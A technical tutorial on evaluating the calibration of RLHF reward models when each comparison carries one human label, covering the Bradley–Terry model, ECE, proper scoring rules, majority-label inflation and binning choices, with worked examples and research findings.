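# Measuring reward model calibration when each comparison has only one human label

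## What a reward model predicts and what it means for the prediction to be calibrated

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the reward, to a language model's response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. They show people a prompt with two responses, ask which response is better, fit the reward model to many of these choices, and then train the chatbot to write responses that get high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose are called annotators, and a prompt with its two responses, A and B, is called a *comparison*.

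Most preference datasets record one choice from one person for each comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for example, crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each of the model's turns, the crowdworker saw two candidate responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

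A reward model trained on people's choices between two responses, A and B, ranks the responses and also predicts the probability that a person will prefer A. This probability is calculated from the difference between the two rewards. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose A. For example, in the comparisons where it gives A a probability of 70%, people should choose A about 70% of the time. Each comparison comes with only one person's choice, which makes calibration harder to check than if we had the percentage of people who prefer A.

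### From two scores to one probability

The translation from rewards to probabilities comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two times in three. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the version that reward models use. Write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The probability becomes e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

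p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This p is the *predicted probability*. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.10 and response B at 1.25. The gap is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and p = 1/(1 + 0.43), or about 0.70. Swapping the two responses changes the gap to −0.85 and the probability to 0.30. A gap of zero gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.10 and 101.25 would give the same 0.70, so a reward of 2.10 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that people should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on comparisons held out of training, and by what happens when they use it, rather than treat its raw scores as amounts of quality.

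To build such a model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. They then train the whole model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In the example above, the loss is 0.36 if the annotator chose A and 1.20 if the annotator chose B. This method is logistic regression on the difference in scores.

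Training therefore already aims at probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as fitting scores whose pairwise probabilities approximate those of a population of people. Whether a given reward model succeeds is an empirical question, because the training data are finite and the Bradley–Terry formula is restrictive. With one score per response, a reward model cannot represent a population in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The question of what a predicted probability should match also arises outside Bradley–Terry models. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) faced it when they trained language models to write out the probability as a number, without using the Bradley–Terry formula.

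### The agreement rate, and one draw from it

People disagree about which of two responses is better, so it is natural to compare p with a proportion. The *annotator pool* is the population from which the annotators come. The *agreement rate* q is the share of that pool that would prefer A to B in a particular comparison. Li and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define it as the true fraction of annotators with that preference. Both treat q as unknown. Observing it directly would require asking the entire pool.

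The typical dataset holds a *single label*, Y, for each comparison. One person from the pool picks a response, and the dataset records Y = 1 for A or Y = 0 for B. If the annotator is chosen at random, Y equals 1 with probability q. Suppose 70 of 100 people would choose A. The dataset then records "A" with probability 0.7 or "B" with probability 0.3, but never "70%". Someone who later reads an "A" cannot tell whether 51, 70 or all 100 of those people would have agreed. A "B" can be a sincere answer from someone in the minority rather than a mistake.

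(The randomness here does not require anyone to be fickle. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference in every comparison, and chance still enters through who happens to get the question.)

This matters because people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets that had several annotators per comparison. Annotators picked opposite sides in about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even though the researchers left out cases where everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference.

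### What calibration means and how to measure it

A reward model is calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1, people choose A in a share c of the comparisons for which the model predicts p = c. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | p = c) = c

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates calibration with weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Each day has only one outcome, just as each comparison here has only one label. No one can observe the true chance of rain on a single day, but anyone can check the forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes over many days.

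The same method works for preferences. Each label has an average value of q, so in a large group of comparisons the share of "A" labels is close to the group's average agreement rate. If a model is calibrated, the comparisons with a prediction of 0.70 therefore have agreement rates that average 0.70, though the individual rates may differ. As Li and colleagues point out, a model whose prediction equals the agreement rate in every comparison is automatically calibrated.

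The usual picture of calibration is the *reliability diagram*. An evaluator sorts comparisons into groups, or bins, with similar predictions and plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of people who chose A on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes departures from the diagonal as suggesting miscalibration, and "suggesting" is the right word, because chance alone also moves the points. An overconfident model, one whose predictions are too extreme, produces a curve flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident model produces an S shape. (Bai and colleagues published an early curve of this kind for reward models, with accuracy plotted against the gap in scores.)

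*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) contains an example of overconfidence. The model was a language model acting as judge rather than a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same. Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 comparisons. Where the judge gave one answer a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, its average probability was 0.80, but the authors chose that answer 66% of the time. On a reliability diagram, this is a point at (0.80, 0.66), well below the diagonal.

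Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If an evaluator always calls the chosen response A, then Y is always 1, people "choose A" 100% of the time in every bin, and the diagram is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026), a software framework for evaluating reward models, avoids this by counting each comparison twice, the second time with the order, label and prediction flipped. An evaluator can also plot against *confidence*, the larger of p and 1 − p, and count how often people chose the response to which the model gave the higher probability.

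The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share choosing A in bin m − average p in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of comparisons in bin m and n is the total. Take 100 comparisons, with A and B in random order, and three bins of equal width:

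| Range of p | Comparisons | Average p | People chose A | Observed share | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 30 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 40 | 0.50 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the predictions miss by eight percentage points on average. Without the absolute values, errors in opposite directions would largely cancel. In this imaginary example, the predictions imply 50 choices of A in total and the actual count is 52, even though both outer bins show overconfidence. The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, object that conventional binning makes reliability diagrams unstable, because the picture changes with arbitrary choices of bin boundaries.

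Two other measures score each prediction against its own label, without bins, and average the scores over all comparisons. Lower is better for both. The *Brier score* uses (p − Y)². The *log loss* uses −ln p when Y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when Y = 0, and is the same quantity that reward models are trained to minimise.

It may seem odd to grade 0.70 against a label that can only be 0 or 1. The best possible answer for a 70/30 comparison gets a penalty whichever way the label falls. But consider the average penalty over many draws from such a comparison:

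| Prediction when q = 0.70 | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

A prediction of 0.70, the true rate, gets the best expected score under both rules. Predicting the true rate is best for any q, and statisticians call scores with this property *strictly proper*. Li and colleagues rely on this property when they train on single binary labels. They prove that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model does best by predicting the agreement rate itself. In the table, predictions of 0.50 and 0.90 have the same expected Brier score, but the overconfident 0.90 has a worse expected log loss. If a model gives A a probability of 0.99 and the annotator picks B, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log loss is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

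### Calibration and accuracy come apart

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. People usually quote this figure for reward models, but high accuracy does not guarantee that a model is calibrated.

Imagine a reward model that gives every response the same score. It predicts 0.50 for every comparison. With both orders counted, people choose A in exactly half of the cases, so the ECE is zero on any dataset whatsoever. This model is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which response is better. (Its Brier score is 0.25 and its log loss 0.69, which is why evaluators like to report one of these next to the ECE. A low ECE alone can come from saying nothing.)

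Multiplying all of a well-calibrated reward model's scores by ten doesn't change any rankings, so its accuracy stays the same. But a score gap of 0.85 becomes 8.5, which raises the predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.9998, even though about three people in ten still prefer the other response.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration and accuracy were strongly but not perfectly correlated among real reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the best of four responses. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the latter categories a small slip ruins the whole answer, so a model's confidence tracks correctness less well. That explanation is a guess, but the imperfect correlation is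 reason enough to measure calibration separately.

### What depends on the probabilities

Developers need calibrated rewards, not just a correct ranking of responses, because the size of a reward gap is itself a training signal. Reinforcement learning pushes the average reward up, so it pushes hardest where the gaps are large. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that RLHF would probably struggle to produce a good chatbot if the reward model ordered responses correctly but got the sizes of the gaps arbitrarily wrong. If people split 55 to 45 over two styles of answer, for example, the matching gap is 0.2. A reward model that reports a gap of 4 would push the chatbot strongly towards a style that nearly half of its users like less. Zhang and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model on MultiPref and found that it erred in this direction. Its average confidence was 0.84 where no annotator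 rejected the majority's choice, and still 0.76 where most annotators had called the comparison a tie.

Researchers also use a reward model's confidence to decide which comparisons to relabel or distrust. *RewardUQ* surveys methods that send uncertain comparisons to annotators, or that filter out or penalise uncertain rewards during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model. Some of these methods estimate uncertainty from the gap in scores, while others train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ. The distinction matters because a prediction near 0.50 can mean either that people are split or that the model has not learned what they prefer. A second opinion helps if the model has not learned the preference, but if people are split, it only adds one more draw from a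 divided population.

An evaluator cannot tell these cases apart just by looking at a file of single labels. In either case, the file contains some comparisons marked "A" and some marked "B", with predictions near 0.50. The evaluator knows p and Y for every comparison but never observes q. Which claims about how p compares with q can the evaluator test using only p and Y?

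## Choose what the predicted probability should match

An evaluator can test p only against labels, which may record one person's choice for each comparison, the majority choice of several people, or an answer that someone has checked. A reward model that is perfectly calibrated to one kind of label will usually look miscalibrated against another, so the evaluator has to choose the target before computing any error.

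### What a prediction of 0.70 means under each target

Suppose a reward model gives response A a probability of 0.70.

If the target is the label of a random annotator, a prediction of 70% for A estimates that 70% of the annotator pool would choose A. This share is the agreement rate q.

If the target is the majority label, a prediction of 70% for A means a 70% chance that most members of a panel would choose A. The label doesn't depend on the size of the majority. A large enough panel would almost always favor A whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer it, so a perfect predictor of majority labels would give A a probability near 1 in both cases.

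If the target is a verified correct answer, such as the checked solution to a maths problem, a prediction of 70% for A means that A is correct in 70% of comparisons like this one. Annotators' preferences don't change the target, even if 90% of them accept a wrong proof.

The right target depends on how the developer will use the predicted probability. A developer who trains a chatbot for a varied public needs the random-annotator target, because the reward gap should be small where people are almost evenly split. The same target suits a developer who wants to predict how often users will prefer a new chatbot to an old one. If people prefer the new chatbot's response by 60 to 40 in every comparison, a random user prefers it 60% of the time, but it wins almost every vote of a large panel. An average of majority predictions would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement. Li and colleagues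 tried to forecast users' preferences between two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts. Human voters preferred the older version 43% of the time. Forecasts from different automated judges ranged from 31% to 74%, and the closest came from judges the researchers had trained to match a distribution of preferences.

The predicted probability should match majority labels when a vote will decide the outcome, for example when three moderators vote on whether a chatbot may give a certain answer. It should match verified answers when the reward model is used to pick the correct solution from several candidates.

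A model calibrated for one of these purposes may not suit another. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares language-model judges with workers' ratings, likewise notes that a score that correctly predicts the average rating does not give the probability that a rating is at least 7. The average is 6 whether everyone rates a response 6 or half the raters give it 3 and half give it 9, but the share of ratings that are at least 7 is zero in the first case and half in the second.

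### Majority labels overstate agreement

The majority label causes the most trouble in practice because it is easy to mistake for a less noisy version of a single label. Taking a vote removes some randomness but also changes the quantity that the label estimates.

Take a comparison with q = 0.70 and ask three random annotators. Most of them choose A if all three do (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). Together that makes 0.784. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

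| Annotators per comparison | Chance that the majority picks A | Gap from a prediction of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.137 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.174 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.283 |
| Very many | nearly 1 | nearly 0.30 |

A reward model that reports q exactly therefore looks underconfident against majority labels, and adding annotators per comparison worsens the effect. Labels from single, randomly chosen annotators don't introduce this bias, because their average is q.

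Majority labels can also hide overconfidence, the fault that evaluators of reward models are usually looking for. A model that predicts 0.837 for every 70/30 comparison is overconfident by almost 14 percentage points about what a random person will choose, yet it gets a perfect calibration score on a test set of five-vote majorities. Majority labels also make calibration figures hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of votes. With three votes, the inflation peaks at 0.096, near q = 0.79, but with 25 votes it is 0.283 at q = 0.70.

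An evaluation can choose the random-annotator target and still compute ECE against majority labels. Li and colleagues aim at the agreement rate and collect ten votes per comparison to estimate it, but for the ECE they follow convention, turning the votes into a majority label and skipping ties. If annotators prefer response A 70% of the time, the majority label for a comparison that isn't skipped is A about 95% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B, one of their two base models, the best judge by ECE is not the best by distance from the vote shares. The judge they trained with a Brier-score reward has the smallest mean squared distance, 0.076, and an ECE of 0.088. The original judge with a simple rescaling of its probabilities has a larger distance, 0.084, but a lower ECE, 0.083. On the other base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the same judge is best on both measures. The votes came from a Gemini model playing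 different personas rather than from people, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The majority labels may not be the whole reason for the reversal, since ECE and squared distance measure different things, but they bias the ECE against a judge that reports the vote shares faithfully.

### Votes as evidence for a correct answer

Vote shares are also a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely before anyone votes, and ten annotators who each independently get it right 70% of the time. Seven choose A and three choose B. The three votes for B cancel three of the votes for A, leaving four. Each remaining vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, so the odds are about 30 to 1, and A is correct with a probability of 97%, although its vote share is only 70%. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the result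 that a majority of moderately reliable, independent voters is almost certain to be right if there are enough of them.

The effect also appears in real data. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) used 39 datasets with several human labels per item and a reference answer, and treated an answer's vote share as the probability that it was correct. The average ECE was 12%, and the vote shares were too low. The ECE was 16.9% on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with ten votes each. They also prove that in a very large crowd the vote share is calibrated for correctness only if the annotators are always right.

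More elaborate methods err in the opposite direction. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and weights the votes accordingly. Its probabilities on the same 39 datasets were too extreme, with an average ECE of 13.6%. One plausible reason is that the model assumes annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a misconception, ten votes carry much less information than ten independent votes would.

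Even where a correct answer exists, "70% of people prefer A" and "A is correct with probability 70%" are separate claims. An evaluator of reward models can use vote shares directly to estimate the first probability, but nearly always needs to rescale them to estimate the second.

### The oracle that fails the test

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known criticism of measuring calibration against majority labels. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. Each item is a pair of sentences, and annotators say whether the second is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. Its creators chose 4,645 items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so disagreement is much more common in the dataset than in ordinary text. In one item, an elderly woman makes a design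 on a loom, and the question is whether she is sewing. The 100 answers split 35, 34 and 31 among the three options.

On one part of this dataset, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the task, with an *oracle*, an imaginary predictor that reports the exact vote shares for every item. The oracle describes the annotators as well as any predictor could, yet it had an ECE of 0.25, higher than RoBERTa's 0.14.

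The oracle's top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin, but its confidence equals the majority's share of the vote. That share averaged 75%, which leaves a gap of 25 points between accuracy and confidence, or an ECE of 0.25. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to assign 100% confidence to its top answer on every item, including the woman at the loom.

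They then applied *temperature scaling*, a common repair for overconfident models. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, which leaves the ranking of the answers alone and makes the probabilities less extreme if the temperature is above 1. (In a reward model, a temperature of 2 would turn a reward gap of 0.85 into 0.425 and a probability of 0.70 into 0.60.) To see whether the repair brought RoBERTa closer to the annotators, Baan and colleagues defined three measures that work on individual items:

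- *DistCE*, the human distribution calibration error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares. With only two responses this is just |p − q|, or rather |p − the observed vote share|.
- *EntCE*, the human entropy calibration error, is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so a negative EntCE means that the model is more decided than the people. It ignores which answer is ahead: a prediction of 0.30 where 70% of people choose A gets a perfect zero.
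- *RankCS*, the human ranking calibration score, is the share of items on which the model puts all the answers in the same order as the annotators do. With two responses it is the same as accuracy against the majority.

| | RoBERTa | With temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
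| Average absolute EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly four fifths of the ECE but only about a seventh of the distance to the human distribution, even though Baan and colleagues tuned the temperature on the test set to see the most the method could do. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that were almost exactly right. Its average EntCE went from −0.26 to 0.12, which means it went from being more certain than the annotators to being less certain than them.

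To judge whether an average DistCE of 0.22 is large, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and used the vote shares as predictions, then repeated this with another draw. The errors of these two small human samples had almost identical distributions. RoBERTa's errors extended to much higher values, with or without temperature scaling.

### Keep the ECE, change the label

Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE is unsuitable wherever people inherently disagree, and that evaluators should instead compare predictions with the distribution of human labels item by item. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) agree about the problem but keep ECE, replacing the majority label with one drawn at random from the annotators' labels. To reduce the noise, they repeat the draw 100 times and average the results.

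With this target, the oracle's ECE is zero apart from sampling noise, because when it predicts 75%, a randomly drawn label agrees with it 75% of the time.

Fitting a temperature can improve calibration against majority labels while worsening it against individual annotators' labels, so an evaluator with only majority labels would wrongly conclude that it helped. Tao and colleagues showed this with a toy problem that has three clusters of points. Annotators all agree on two of the clusters but split 70/30 on the middle one. The researchers used majority labels both to train a small neural network and to fit a temperature. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the probabilities more extreme. That would be correct if annotators also agreed on the middle cluster. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels sampled at random from the annotators.

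On ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues fitted temperatures on half of the items and measured the ECE against random labels on the rest:

| Labels used to fit the temperature | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no scaling) | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Majority label | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| All 100 labels | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| One random label per item | 2.82% | 3.20% |

The last row matters most for preference data. Training on one random label per item worked as well as training on all 100. Tao and colleagues suggest that the single label did slightly better because its randomness acted as mild regularisation, but chance seems a more likely explanation, since their results on this dataset varied by about half a percentage point between random splits. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, the single-label result was within 0.6 points of the result from the full distribution. Four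 of those combinations used skin images with simulated dermatologists, so they are weaker evidence about real people. In a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, the error from fitting to the majority label grew with the number of annotators, as expected from the arithmetic of majority votes.

Tao and colleagues have the stronger argument about which label to use. The majority label causes the oracle's bad score, which disappears when the label changes. A dataset with one label per comparison already has the right kind of label for computing ECE, provided each annotator is drawn at random from the pool.

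A low ECE against random labels does not show that p is close to q in any particular comparison. The reward model that predicts 0.50 for everything has an ECE of zero and a large DistCE. Baan and colleagues' contrast between ECE and DistCE is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because they computed ECE against majority labels and DistCE against vote shares, so part of the difference comes from the change of target. Their case for measuring items individually doesn't depend on that contrast, though, and Tao and colleagues also report Brier scores and log losses alongside ECE.

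Item-level measures need many labels per item, and DistCE is especially misleading with only one. Baan and colleagues list it among the proper scoring rules, but it is proper only when the prediction is compared with the full distribution of human labels. If q = 0.70 and an evaluator averages |p − Y| over single labels, a prediction of 0.70 has an expected error of 0.42 and a prediction of 1 has an expected error of 0.30, so the measure would favor the overconfident model. The squared error in the Brier score does not have this problem.

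### Aggregated labels in training

The same inflation affects a reward model that learns from majority labels. Under the log loss, the best prediction is the true frequency of whatever label the developer supplies. For a comparison with q = 0.70, training on single labels moves the prediction towards 0.70 and the reward gap towards 0.85. Training on majorities of five moves them towards 0.837 and 1.64. The chatbot then trains on a reward gap almost twice as large as the one that matches people's preferences.

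For datasets with several labels per item, *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) recommends picking one annotator at random each time. Its training method gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all the annotators and doesn't require knowing who they are.

Recent experiments on text classification support the worry about aggregation. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* finds that averaging people's ratings, or reducing them to yes or no, produces systematic miscalibration in subjective tasks, and that training on the whole distribution of ratings leaves much less miscalibration to correct afterwards. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) adds that keeping the disagreement need not improve classification, but can bring the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' uncertainty. A developer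 who measures only whether the labels are correct may therefore see no benefit.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the probabilities of a model already trained on majority labels recovered most of the gain from training on the distribution of ratings. This held for three datasets, on bullying, abuse and irony. The main dataset has five ratings of bullying severity for each of thousands of Instagram comments, and all five raters agreed on only 4.1% of the comments in the study. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of ratings. The same adjustment may therefore help when a reward model cannot be retrained.

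None of these experiments used a reward model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports overconfidence on contested posts in a hate-speech dataset and suggests that reward models have the same problem, but it presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The log loss argument applies to any model trained on majority labels. How much the problem matters in a given reward model depends on how many of its training comparisons had several votes. It doesn't arise in a dataset where each comparison has only one label.

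### Write the target down

An evaluator can avoid most of these confusions by first writing one sentence that states which event p is the probability of. The sentence needs four details.

The definition of the target should name the annotator pool, because q is defined only for a particular pool. Baan and colleagues warn that even the votes from a single experiment may mix groups with different distributions, and a reward model that gives one probability per comparison cannot match two groups that disagree. The definition should also describe the circumstances of labelling. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses in their own conversations, and someone who reads the transcript later may want something different from a response.

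The definition of the target probability should include the instructions given to annotators. With *prescriptive* instructions, annotators apply a rubric; with *descriptive* ones, they give their own opinion. Annotators can agree at very different rates on the same two responses depending on whether they are asked "Which response follows the safety policy?" or "Which response do you like better?"

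The evaluator should specify how ties count toward the target probability. Suppose 35 of 100 annotators prefer A, 15 prefer B and 50 call it a tie. If the evaluator drops the ties, A's share of the votes is 0.70. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A's share is 0.60. Without a tie option, it could have been anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, depending on how those 50 annotators chose.

Finally, it should state how many votes are behind each label and how the evaluator handles ties. Bisharat and colleagues excluded 15.5% of the bullying comments from their majority-label comparisons because no severity level got the most votes. Such exclusions remove many of the most contested items, so people appear to agree more in the remaining test set than they really do. If a dataset stores several votes per comparison, an evaluator who wants the random-annotator target can keep every comparison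 and draw one vote at random from each.

A complete definition of the predicted probability might read: "p is the probability that one English-speaking crowdworker, chosen at random from those who passed our screening test, picks A when we ask which response is more helpful and do not allow ties." If the target is instead the majority choice of five crowdworkers, "one" becomes "at least three of five", and the correct value of p for a comparison where 70% of crowdworkers would pick A changes from 0.70 to 0.837.

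## Compute the calibration error from single labels and estimate its sampling noise

After writing down the target, the evaluator can measure how far the predictions are from it. Usually, the file has one label per comparison and the target is the choice of one random annotator. The calculation takes a few lines of code. Most wrong results come from how the evaluator prepared the file or from mistaking sampling noise for miscalibration.

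### Hold out whole prompts

A reward model has to be tested on prompts it did not train on, not just on new comparisons, because datasets often hold several comparisons for one prompt. For example, an annotator who ranks four responses produces six comparisons. A random split might put "A beats B" and "A beats C" in the training set and "A beats D" in the test set. A model that has memorised A as a winner will then correctly predict the test label with high confidence, so its accuracy and calibration will both look better than they would on new prompts.

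The evaluator should therefore put all comparisons from the same prompt in the same set. When each chatbot turn in a conversation produced a comparison, as in the data of Bai and colleagues, the whole conversation should go in one set.

An evaluator who also wants to adjust the probabilities needs another set of prompts for that. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) splits 50,000 labelled photographs into three sets: 20,000 to adjust an image classifier's probabilities, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error. Preference datasets are rarely large enough for three sets. The set for choosing bins is the one to give up, because bin boundaries do little harm if they depend only on the predictions and not on the labels.

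### Order A and B without looking at the label

When the chosen response is always A, every label is 1, and even a perfectly calibrated model can get a large ECE. Suppose the model gives its favored response a probability of 0.70 in every comparison. Annotators pick that response 70% of the time, so the chosen response has a predicted probability of 0.70 in 70% of rows and 0.30 in the rest, for an average of 0.58. The observed share is 1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.42. An ECE equal to one minus the average predicted probability of the chosen response indicates this mistake. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that, with this layout, only a model that is always right and always certain can score zero.

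Entering each comparison in both orders (mirroring) fixes this, and so does working with confidence or shuffling A and B at random. Shen and colleagues recommend mirroring and note that it gives the same ECE as working with confidence. If the model has confidence c in a comparison, and h is 1 when the annotator chose the response the model favored and 0 otherwise, mirroring produces one row with prediction c and label h, and another with prediction 1 − c and label 1 − h. In the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap is |average h − average c|. The mirror images of its rows fill the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, where the gap is |(1 − average h) − (1 − average c)|, which is the same number. Mirroring doubles the total number of rows, so each of these bins has half the weight that the single bin has in a table of confidences, and together they add the same amount to the ECE.

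This only works if 0.5 is a bin boundary. With 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1, a common default, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both comparisons and their mirror images. Its average prediction and its share of A labels are therefore both exactly 0.5, whatever the annotators chose. If they choose the favored response 60% of the time when the model gives it 0.52, the ECE does not include that error. This is a risk for reward models because *RewardUQ* found that the predictions of smaller ones cluster around 0.5. Using an even number of equal-width bins avoids the problem.

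Shuffling is also valid but noisier, because it spreads the same comparisons over twice as many bins. With 1,000 comparisons and bins 0.05 wide, shuffling leaves an average of 50 labels per bin, while confidence leaves 100. So confidence is the better choice for the ECE. (A language model that reads both responses in one prompt may not give exactly 1 − p when they trade places. For such a judge, the evaluator has to run both orders. A reward model that scores each response separately doesn't have this problem.)

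### Decide what a tie counts as

If annotators were allowed to call ties, the evaluator has to drop them or record them as 0.5. Shen and colleagues dropped the ties from one of their datasets, which consists of votes from a website where users compare two chatbots.

An evaluator can either drop ties or count each as half a win, as long as the model's training data followed the same rule. Otherwise, the mismatch looks like miscalibration. With 35 votes for A, 15 for B and 50 ties, a model that learned from data without ties should predict 0.70. An evaluator who counts ties as halves will get a win rate of 0.60 and think the model is overconfident by ten points.

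Some evaluators break ties with a coin flip, which gives the same average as counting each tie as 0.5 but adds noise. In this comparison, the variance of one label is 0.115 if ties count as 0.5 and 0.24 if a coin decides. It also helps to print the number of ties in each bin before dropping them. Many ties among comparisons with a confidence of 0.9 suggest that the model is overconfident, and dropping them hides this.

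### Choose the bins

*Equal-width* bins divide the range of predictions into equal intervals. *Equal-count* bins each hold the same number of comparisons, so they are narrower where predictions are more common.

Choosing the number of bins involves a trade-off between hiding errors and adding noise. Wide bins hide errors because a prediction that is too high and one that is too low can cancel if they land in the same bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can only lower the true calibration error. In their test on photographs, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins revealed at least twice as much. But those bins had well over a thousand labels each. With few labels per bin, chance creates apparent calibration errors. In Pavlovic's toy example with nine data points, going from five bins to ten leaves five bins empty and two with a single point each.

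Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the trade-off by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers to create artificial models with a known calibration error, then measured how far various estimates were from it. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. Equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates than equal-width ones.

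That result may not carry over in full to preference data. Image classifiers are nearly certain about most pictures, so equal-width bins leave a huge group at the top and a few stragglers elsewhere. Reward models have more evenly spread predictions. Still, equal-count bins make every point on the diagram about equally reliable, and that is reason enough to prefer them. Ten bins of confidence are a sensible start for a few thousand comparisons. The evaluator should then repeat the calculation with five and twenty, since a conclusion that depends on the number of bins isn't worth much. (Another way out is to collect several labels per comparison or, as Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, propose, to ask annotators for a number instead of a choice.)

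### Plot the bins, then compute the ECE

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 different prompts, in five equal-count bins of confidence:

| Comparisons | Average confidence | People chose the favored response | Observed share | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.53 | 110 | 0.55 | +0.02 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 112 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 128 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
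| 200 | 0.77 | 136 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 158 | 0.79 | −0.10 |

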